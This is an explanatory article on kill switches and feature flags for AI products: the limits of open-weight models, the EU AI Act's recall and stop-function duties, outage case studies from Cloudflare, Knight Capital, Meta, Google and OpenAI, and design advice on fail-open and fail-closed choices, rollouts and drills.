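Mozilla's *Block generative AI features with Firefox AI controls* describes the panel's limits. The panel does not cover older kinds of machine learning that rank or classify things. Extensions that users add to the browser can still call outside AI services. The panel also does not control websites or search engines, so a user who removes the chatbot from the sidebar can still open it as a web page.

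An employer can take the choice away from the user. By Firefox 155, administrators could block six categories of AI feature on company computers and lock the settings, according to eWeek's *Firefox 155 Expands AI, but Enterprise Controls Still Have Mobile Gaps*. Mozilla's public documentation described no equivalent policy for phones, so a company that wanted to ban the features everywhere would need another control for employees' phones.

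### Why published weights have no central switch

An open-weight model has weights that its developer has published for download. Webster (2026) points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that anyone with enough computing power can use such a model however they like. The developer can take down its own download page and release a better version, but it has no connection to the copies other people run and often no record of who has them.

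Whoever runs a copy of the model controls its switch. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models for customer support, on infrastructure in the United States, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). One is part of an assistant that handles about 80,000 interactions a day. Airbnb has no commercial agreement with a Chinese developer, so Alibaba has no account to suspend. Airbnb or its hosting company can turn the assistant off without asking Alibaba.

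This independence protects Airbnb if Alibaba changes its prices or the Chinese government restricts exports. It is a drawback if someone discovers a dangerous flaw, because Alibaba can publish a warning but can't disable the model.

The Airbnb case comes from a November 2026 report by the Republican chairmen of two US House committees, who fear that American companies are becoming dependent on Chinese models. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*, reports a warning that removing entrenched models would take several years and cost taxpayers billions.

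In their foreword, published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), the chairmen wrote that removing entrenched foreign technology "takes years" and that replacing AI models "can take months of work". Their example of entrenched technology was network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. A House committee warned about that equipment in 2012, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it.

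Both estimates could be right. A company that knows where it uses a model may need only months to adapt and test a substitute. Replacing the model across a whole economy could take years, because people can modify it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin. The comparison with Huawei is imperfect because replacing a model doesn't require work on cell towers, though an inspector can find a radio on a tower more easily than a model inside a product.

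The chairmen recommend an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product. This would help companies withdraw any model urgently, whatever country it came from, because a company can't turn off a model it doesn't know it has. The chairmen also want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure.

Safeguards in a published model are also hard to preserve. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, a few thousand dollars' worth of computing is enough to strip them from a recent model by the Chinese company Zhipu. So a developer that can't turn off a copy also can't count on it to keep refusing harmful requests.

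### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act puts its main duties of this kind on providers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. A provider is usually the company that develops or commissions a system and sells it under its own name. A deployer is an organisation that uses the system in its work. A recruitment company that builds its product on another developer's model is normally the provider of the high-risk system. It also controls the product's flags, so the law fits the technology fairly well.

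When a provider switches off a hosted product for existing customers, engineers would call it a suspension, but under the Act it can be a recall. Article 3 defines recall as getting back systems that deployers already have, taking them out of service or disabling their use. It defines withdrawal as any measure that aims to prevent a system in the supply chain from becoming available on the market.

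Under Article 20, a provider that has reason to think its high-risk system breaks the rules must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate. It must also inform distributors and, where applicable, deployers. If the system endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must investigate the causes and tell the authorities.

Under Article 14, the people who oversee the system while it runs must be able, where appropriate and proportionate, to interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that halts it in a safe state.

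| Requirement | Can a server-side flag satisfy it alone? |
|---|---|
| Withdrawal | Partly. It can refuse new customers of a hosted service, but it can't stop resellers from passing on installable copies |
| Recall | Yes for a fully hosted system, if the flag covers every customer and every route. No for copies on customers' own machines |
| Corrective action | Only the disabling. The provider still has to inform others and, if it wants the system back in use, repair it |
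| Stop function | Only if the person overseeing the system can use it and the system halts safely |

The end user's need for a switch is easy to overlook. A recruiter who notices that the software is rejecting every applicant over 50 can't use a flag on the provider's internal web page and needs a control in the product itself. That control also has to leave the work in a sensible state, perhaps by holding the remaining applications for a person to read.

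The Act originally applied these duties to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. The EU's "digital omnibus", a set of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, postpones them. The version that the European Parliament and member states negotiated in 2026 moves the date to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as lifts and toys.

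Developers of general-purpose models have separate duties, most of which began in August 2025. Since August 2026, the European Commission has also been able to ask them to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A developer that hosts its model can comply by refusing requests to the model, but one that has published the weights can only stop offering the download.

### Deployment corrections and what governments have adopted

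O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) made an early proposal for this kind of response in *Deployment Corrections*. They borrowed from incident response in cybersecurity and described five measures that a developer could take after releasing a dangerous model:

- restricting which users have access
- limiting how often they can use the model
- removing capabilities or features
- blocking particular uses
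- shutting the model down

They advised developers to keep control over access to their models, maintain teams that prepare for corrections, and make sure customers' terms allow those corrections. They excluded open-weight models from the proposal.

Companies now use several of these measures. X restricted Grok's image editing to subscribers, and Google removed a feature from Google Earth. Web companies were restricting accounts and features long before 2023, so these examples don't show that either company was following the paper.

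Governments have adopted parts of the idea. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies accepted the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, promising to explain what they would do if a model's risks reached thresholds set in advance. Signatories to the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, go further by agreeing to restrict, withdraw or recall a model if necessary when they can't keep its most serious risks acceptable.

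California's SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", but only of models under their control. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. A year later he signed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents and to report such incidents to the state, but doesn't require them to be able to shut a model down.

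These measures apply mainly to model developers, who often can't turn off a single function in someone else's product. A supply contract could partly address this by requiring the customer to keep a tested flag for each AI function. It could also require an emergency contact who is available at night, so the model developer can ask the customer to turn off one function before revoking the key.

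## How switches fail

A switch may not work when an operator needs it. A kill switch can crash the product around it, a flag can change by mistake, and operators who know what to turn off may be unable to reach the controls.

### Cloudflare's kill switch on 5 December 2025

Cloudflare runs servers that sit between websites and their visitors, and its firewall blocks malicious requests. For about 25 minutes on 5 December 2025, one of its own kill switches broke the websites of customers who account for about 28% of the web traffic it carries, according to the report Cloudflare (2025) published that day.

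The trouble began when Cloudflare responded to a serious security flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. To protect more customers, Cloudflare wanted its firewall to read up to 1 MB of each request instead of 128 KB, and it started rolling out the change gradually. An internal tool for testing new firewall rules couldn't handle the larger size. Nobody needed the tool at the time, and it had no effect on customers, so engineers turned it off. They used a different system to do this, which sends a change to every server within seconds and can't roll it out gradually.

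Each firewall rule has a filter, which selects requests, and an action, such as "block" or "log". One action, "execute", runs another set of rules. The testing tool ran its rules this way, so turning it off meant applying the kill switch to an "execute" rule. Engineers had used the kill switch in several earlier incidents, and they followed its written procedure, but they had never applied it to a rule of this type.

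In simplified form, the code worked like this:

```
# Part 1: run the rules
for each rule:
    if the kill switch covers the rule:
        skip it
    else if rule.action == "execute":
        run the inner rules
        rule.execute = where to find their results

# Part 2: collect the results
for each rule:
    if rule.action == "execute":
        look up the results using rule.execute
```

Part 1 correctly skipped the rule. Part 2 checked only the rule's action, which was still "execute", and then looked for an object that Part 1 had not created. The program stopped with an error, and the visitor got an error code instead of the website. A check in Part 2 that the object existed would have prevented this.

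The bug had been in the code for many years. It affected only customers who still used Cloudflare's older proxy, the software that passes requests along, with Cloudflare's standard set of managed rules. The newer proxy, written in another programming language, handled the same change without error.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 08:47 | The kill switch began to spread, and errors started |
| 08:48 | It had reached the whole network |
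| 08:50 | Automatic alerts led Cloudflare to declare an incident |
| 09:11 | Engineers reversed the change |
| 09:12 | The reversal had reached the whole network, and traffic recovered |

Detection took three minutes, and the reversal took one minute to spread. The 21 minutes in between made up most of the outage, even though Cloudflare found the cause shortly after making the change. *Code Orange* (2025), a plan Cloudflare published two weeks later, partly explains the delay. Security systems kept staff from reaching the tools they needed for the repair.

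In *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (Surfing Complexity, 2025), Hochstein calls himself a "huge fan" of kill switches but points out that every reliability feature adds complexity, which can cause unforeseen failures. Cloudflare's kill switch had worked before, but only on other kinds of rule. An AI product's switch could fail the same way if it has turned off web search a dozen times but is then used for the first time on a tool that calls other tools. Teams should test a switch on each kind of function it can turn off, along with any code that uses the function's results.

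### Forgotten flags

Teams are unlikely to test the off state of a flag they have forgotten. In *Feature Toggle Dynamics in Large-Scale Systems*, Tërnava (2026) traced the flags that developers added to and removed from two large programs, GitLab and Kubernetes, which manages software across many machines.

| | Kubernetes | GitLab |
|---|---|---|
| Period | January 2017 to August 2025 | July 2020 to August 2025 |
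| Flags added | 603 | 3,442 |
| Flags removed | 448 | 3,038 |
| Flags active at the end | 155 | 403 |
| Median lifespan | 734 days | 185 days |
| Active flags that had outlived every removed flag | 8 | 25 |

The two medians are similar when counted in releases. Kubernetes has a new release about every three months and GitLab every month, so a typical flag lasts about six releases in both projects.

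Flag additions exceeded removals by 35% in Kubernetes and 13% in GitLab. The Kubernetes figure is probably too low, because the method counted a flag as removed and added again when developers only rewrote or reordered the list. Three such cleanups account for about 211 additions. If the totals include all of them, the real numbers are closer to 392 added and 237 removed, a surplus of about 65%.

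GitLab and Kubernetes generally intend their flags to be temporary, but one Kubernetes flag has guarded a feature in its earliest test stage since 2019. Age alone doesn't prove that a flag has been neglected, because a kill switch should stay in place and GitLab's count includes some flags meant for operators.

GitLab's 403 on-off flags have 2^403 possible combinations, or about 2 × 10^121. A computer testing a billion combinations every second since the Big Bang would have tested about 4 × 10^26 of them by now.

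A team can still test a useful selection of combinations. Turning off each flag by itself, with the others at their live settings, takes 403 runs. All four possible settings of each of the 81,003 pairs of flags can be covered in 12 well-chosen runs, because each run tests one setting of every pair. Cloudflare's bug needed only two conditions, a kill switch and an "execute" rule, so a test of this kind could have found it if engineers had also varied the rule's action. Testing pairs can still miss faults that need three or more particular settings.

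### Knight Capital's reused flag

An old flag is especially dangerous if someone gives it a new meaning. Knight Capital, an American stock trading firm, did this in 2012 and lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes of trading. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, sets out what happened:

1. In 2003 Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg but left its code in the order router, the program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market.
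2. Power Peg relied on a counter to stop it once a customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the router and didn't retest Power Peg.
3. In 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme. The new code reused the flag that had once activated Power Peg, and Knight planned to delete the old code at the same time.
4. Knight installed the new code in stages from 27 July, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. Knight didn't require a second person to check.
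5. On 1 August, orders carrying the flag reached all eight servers. Seven ran the new code. The eighth ran Power Peg, which had no working counter and kept sending orders.

From 212 customer orders, the router made about 4 million trades in 397 million shares.

Knight had a chance to catch the mistake before trading opened at 9:30 a.m. From about 8:01, an internal system sent staff 97 emails containing the phrase "Power Peg disabled". But Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

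The attempted rollback made things worse. Engineers restored the old software on the seven healthy servers while orders using the flag's new meaning were still arriving, so the flag activated Power Peg on those servers too.

The SEC found that Knight's technical staff lacked clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. If the losses built up steadily, disconnecting the router after five minutes would have saved about $400 million. Knight agreed to pay another $12 million to settle the case (SEC, 2013).

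This flag was sent with each order rather than stored centrally, but the same mistake is possible with either kind. A new name would have been much safer, because a server without the new code would have had no code to run for an unfamiliar flag. Reusing a flag is even riskier in phone apps, where copies with the old code can stay installed for years.

### Switches that misfire

Meta's emergency push for phone apps misfired in 2021 because of a safety precaution. Guo and colleagues explain that some phones had corrupted storage, which made many settings look wrong. At the time, each emergency push corrected only one setting, so engineers programmed the apps to treat a large number of pushed settings as a sign of corruption and return every setting to its compiled default.

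This worked for years, but Meta's drills for turning off less important features grew, and in 2021 the number of pushed settings passed the limit. Apps on many phones then discarded all their current settings. During a real shortage of server capacity, some features could have turned back on, depending on their defaults, when Meta needed them off.

A flag can also change by accident. Google Compute Engine rents out virtual machines, including cheaper "Spot" machines that Google can take back when it needs the capacity. On 19 May 2025 a configuration change disabled a flag that controlled how these machines reported their state to other systems. Google normally rolls out such changes gradually, but the safety checks that enforce this didn't run, so the change spread quickly.

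Spot machines then got stuck while shutting down. The growing backlog slowed the creation of all kinds of machines in two large American regions, and the typical wait went from seconds to minutes. Machines that were already running kept working. From the times in Google Cloud's *Google Compute Engine (GCE) issue impacting multiple dependent GCP services across zones* (2025), the stages lasted as follows:

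| Stage | Duration |
|---|---|
| From the start to the first alert | 45 minutes |
| From the alert to the start of the rollback | 6 hours 21 minutes |
| Rollback | 26 minutes |
| Remaining recovery | 1 hour 10 minutes |

The disabled flag's symptoms built up slowly, unlike the immediate crash caused by Cloudflare's kill switch, and appeared in a different place from the cause. This probably explains why diagnosis took so long. An alert whenever a flag changes outside a planned rollout could shorten diagnosis. Google paused further flag rollouts for the affected system and promised to audit its safety checks.

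### When operators can't reach the controls

Within minutes of an outage on 11 December 2024, OpenAI's engineers knew which program they had to remove, but they couldn't remove it. The company runs its services on hundreds of Kubernetes clusters, groups of machines that each have a control plane. It had added the program that day to collect measurements from these control planes. In large clusters, thousands of machines sent resource-intensive requests to the control plane at once and overwhelmed it.

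The part of a cluster that answers users can mostly run without the control plane, but OpenAI's services relied on the control plane to look up one another's network addresses. Each machine kept a temporary copy of those addresses, so the services kept working for up to 20 minutes, which hid the damage while the new program was still spreading. A test on a smaller cluster had shown no problem.

OpenAI's *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues* (2024) gives these times:

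| Pacific time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:51 to 3:20 p.m. | The change reached all clusters |
| 3:13 p.m. | Alerts reached engineers |
| 3:16 p.m. | Engineers identified the cause, and customers began to notice problems |
| 3:40 p.m. | The effect on customers peaked |
| 4:36 p.m. | The first cluster recovered |
| 7:38 p.m. | All clusters had recovered |

Engineers needed the control plane to delete the program, but the program had overloaded it. OpenAI called this the "locked out effect". The engineers tried to regain access in three ways at once: shrinking the clusters, blocking new requests to the control plane and giving it more computing power. The first cluster recovered 80 minutes after they had found the cause.

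Cloudflare's customers had a similar problem during another outage, on 18 November 2025. The Cloudflare dashboard uses one of the company's own products, Turnstile, to check that the person logging in is human. When Turnstile stopped working, customers couldn't change their settings unless they were already logged in or had an access token for their software. A company whose engineers change flags through an AI assistant would have the same problem if the assistant ran on the model that had failed.

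The controls for a service can fail while the service itself keeps running. On 26 November 2026, Cloudflare's dashboard and some related APIs were partly unavailable, while security features on its network kept working, according to outages.live's *Cloudflare Dashboard and Cloudflare API service issues* (2026). APIStatus.watch's *Cloudflare incident on Nov 25, 2026* (2026) reports that some customers' changes to firewall rules were slow to take effect the day before. Both incidents were minor compared with the outages of 2025, but a customer who urgently needed to block something would have had to wait or find another way.

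### Failing open and failing closed

When an AI feature can't reach its flag service, it can't check whether operators have withdrawn it. It can fail open, which means running as if the check had passed, or fail closed, which means stopping. It can also keep using the last known setting, as Airbnb's services do, which Cloudflare calls "fail stale".

Cloudflare now uses the last good setting where it can. If there isn't one, each product fails open or closed depending on whether a reduced service is better than none. For example, if the bot detector can't read its data, visitors can still reach the website. This suits Cloudflare, whose customers mainly want their websites to stay up, but it also lets some bots through.

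For an AI feature, the choice depends on three quantities. Let p be the chance that operators have withdrawn the feature since the server last received an update, H the hourly harm from running a withdrawn feature, and B the hourly cost of stopping a good one. Stopping is better when:

p × H > (1 − p) × B

If p is 1%, the harm has to be more than 99 times the cost. But p may sometimes be much higher, because the incident that cut off the flag service may also be the reason operators want to turn the feature off.

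Different functions in the same product need different rules. A reasonable set might be:

| Function | If the flag service is unreachable |
|---|---|
| Spelling suggestions | Keep the last setting indefinitely |
| Document summaries | Keep the last setting for an hour, then show headings |
| Safety filter | Keep filtering |
| An agent's payment tool | Refuse new payments at once |

The safety filter can also fail while the flag service is working. Failing open would then send users unfiltered answers, while failing closed would stop the product. Some requests were stopped this way in February 2026, when the filter shared by Google's Gemini models broke. A company could instead allow only its lowest-risk functions until the filter recovers.

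A time limit, like the one for summaries, helps when a server is cut off for hours. But if the flag service fails, every server can reach its limit at the same time, which turns the feature off for everyone. The limit should be longer than the company normally takes to repair the flag service, unless the feature is too dangerous to leave running that long.

### The dispute over speed

Changing every machine at once is the fastest way to stop harm, but also the fastest way to spread a mistake. Cloudflare's system for sending out settings reaches 90% of its servers within seconds, and both of its outages in late 2025 followed a change that spread this way. The company already released new software in stages, first to employees' traffic and then to free customers before anyone else, but it hadn't done the same with settings. It concluded in *Code Orange* that instant global changes are often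 useful but "rarely necessary".

In *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, Gergely finds the same pattern in other companies' outages, including a seven-hour one at Meta in 2021 and one in 2023 that cost the software company Datadog $5 million. Google Cloud's June 2025 outage, which began with a faulty policy that reached every region within seconds, also fits this pattern. But Gergely thinks gradual configuration rollouts make little sense for smaller companies, because they take a lot of work to build and then slow down every change.

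Hochstein objects that waiting is risky too. Cloudflare was hurrying in December because attackers could already exploit the flaw in React. He also warns against drawing strong conclusions from two outages so close together. If 12 independent accidents happen at random times in a year, the chance of exactly one in each month is about 0.005%, so clusters are normal. This is a good reason not to conclude that Cloudflare is becoming less reliable in general, but it is a weaker argument against gradual changes, because the two outages spread in the same way.

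Whether to turn a feature off gradually or all at once depends on how quickly the harm builds up. The summariser from the earlier example produces 100 dangerous summaries a day. Turning it off steadily over 20 minutes instead of all at once would let through about 0.7 more of them. If the switch had a bug like Cloudflare's, turning it off everywhere at once could take down the whole editor, so a gradual change is clearly better here. But if an agent is sending 1,000 fraudulent payments a minute, the same 20 minutes would allow about 10,000 more, and many companies would risk a short outage to stop them.

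### Cloudflare's repairs in 2026

*Code Orange*, which Cloudflare published on 19 December 2025, aimed mainly to roll out configuration gradually, make each product fail predictably, and give staff emergency access to the tools they need during an outage. Cloudflare hoped to finish the main tasks by the end of March 2026.

In February, the repair work itself caused an outage. Some customers bring their own internet addresses to Cloudflare, which tells other networks where to find them. Staff used to remove these addresses by hand when customers asked, and Cloudflare wanted to automate the job. *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026) describes how the new program requested a list of addresses awaiting deletion but left the value of the "pending_delete" flag blank. The server treated the blank as if the flag were absent and returned every customer's addresses, and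 the program started deleting them all.

The deletion worked through the list in order, so an engineer could stop it after 50 minutes, when about 1,100 of the 4,306 address blocks had gone offline. An instant deletion would have removed all of them. Many customers could restore their own addresses from the dashboard, but about 300 blocks had also lost their service settings. Engineers had to send these settings to every machine on the network again, which took from 21:08 to 23:03 UTC.

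Cloudflare was already building a faster way to return to a known good state, but it wasn't ready. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on Feb 20 Cloudflare outage* (2026) describes this as unavoidable, since a known risk remains until the work to remove it is finished. Cloudflare also plans a circuit breaker that will stop changes that happen too quickly or affect too many customers. Such a breaker has to allow for emergencies, or it could block a large withdrawal that operators intended, much as Meta's corruption check did.

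By 1 May, Cloudflare had reported completing the work that would have prevented the two outages of 2025. A new system called Snapstone packages configuration changes, releases them gradually and reverses them if measurements get worse. Teams can use it for data files or individual flags, including the kind behind the December outage. Cloudflare says its internal changes no longer reach the whole network instantly "in most cases", so some may still do so.

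Cloudflare has also written engineering rules that AI code reviewers apply to every proposed change. One rule requires programs to check that the systems they depend on are in an expected state. The company says these rules would have stopped the code behind both outages. That's believable, but engineers wrote the rules knowing what had gone wrong, so an unfamiliar fault will be a better test.

### The case for a separate fast path

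Rolling out every change gradually would also slow down kill switches. Meta avoids this on phones by keeping its emergency push separate from the ordinary route. Guo and colleagues recommend an emergency push for every configuration system.

Cloudflare's list of repairs after the November outage included "enabling more global kill switches for features", according to sysdesign-wiki's *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (2025). But less than three weeks later, a kill switch sent to every server at once caused the next outage. Sending a change to every server at once is therefore safe only if engineers have already tested it.

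The best design is probably to have a short list of switches that can only move a function to a known fallback, and to roll out every other change gradually. Prompt edits and new filter rules would go through the gradual rollout, because nobody can test the exact change in advance. A switch that turns off an agent's payment tool could be on the list if the team had recently used that switch.

Even the fast path can include a very short canary. If Cloudflare had first applied its kill switch to a random 1% of servers for three minutes, the bug would have broken about 0.28% of its traffic instead of 28%. Engineers would have needed to measure those servers separately, as in any canary release. Most withdrawals can wait three minutes, but an operator could skip the wait when people are losing money or in physical danger.

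### Drills and permission to act

Emergency access is often too narrow because the restrictions on it also protect customers' data. Cloudflare used to give emergency access, known as "break glass", to only a handful of people, and even they could reach only some of the tools they needed. It has since built backup ways to authorise staff for 18 key services, and more than 200 employees practised using them on 7 April 2026. OpenAI has promised emergency access to its control planes, tests that deliberately roll out bad changes, and exercises in replacing a whole cluster quickly.

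With wider access, someone using a stolen account could more easily turn off a safety filter. One compromise is to let a single on-call engineer move a function to its safer state but require a second person to move it back. One engineer could then turn the summariser off, and turn the safety filter on or make it stricter, but could not disable the filter alone.

Staff also need to know when they are allowed to act. Knight's staff watched unusually large positions build up but had no rule for when to disconnect. A written rule might let the on-call engineer turn off an AI agent's payments after two confirmed cases of money going to the wrong person, without asking a manager or finding the cause first. The company should make clear that it won't punish false alarms, or the engineer may wait for more cases before acting.

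A drill for the summariser could start with 1% of users at a quiet time. The team would turn the feature off through the emergency route, without using the usual login system, and time how long it took for all summaries to stop. They would check that users saw the headings, that the weekly email digest still went out and that queued jobs had paused, then turn everything back on. Later drills could include more users and several switches at once, because Meta's fault appeared only when its drills turned off many features together.
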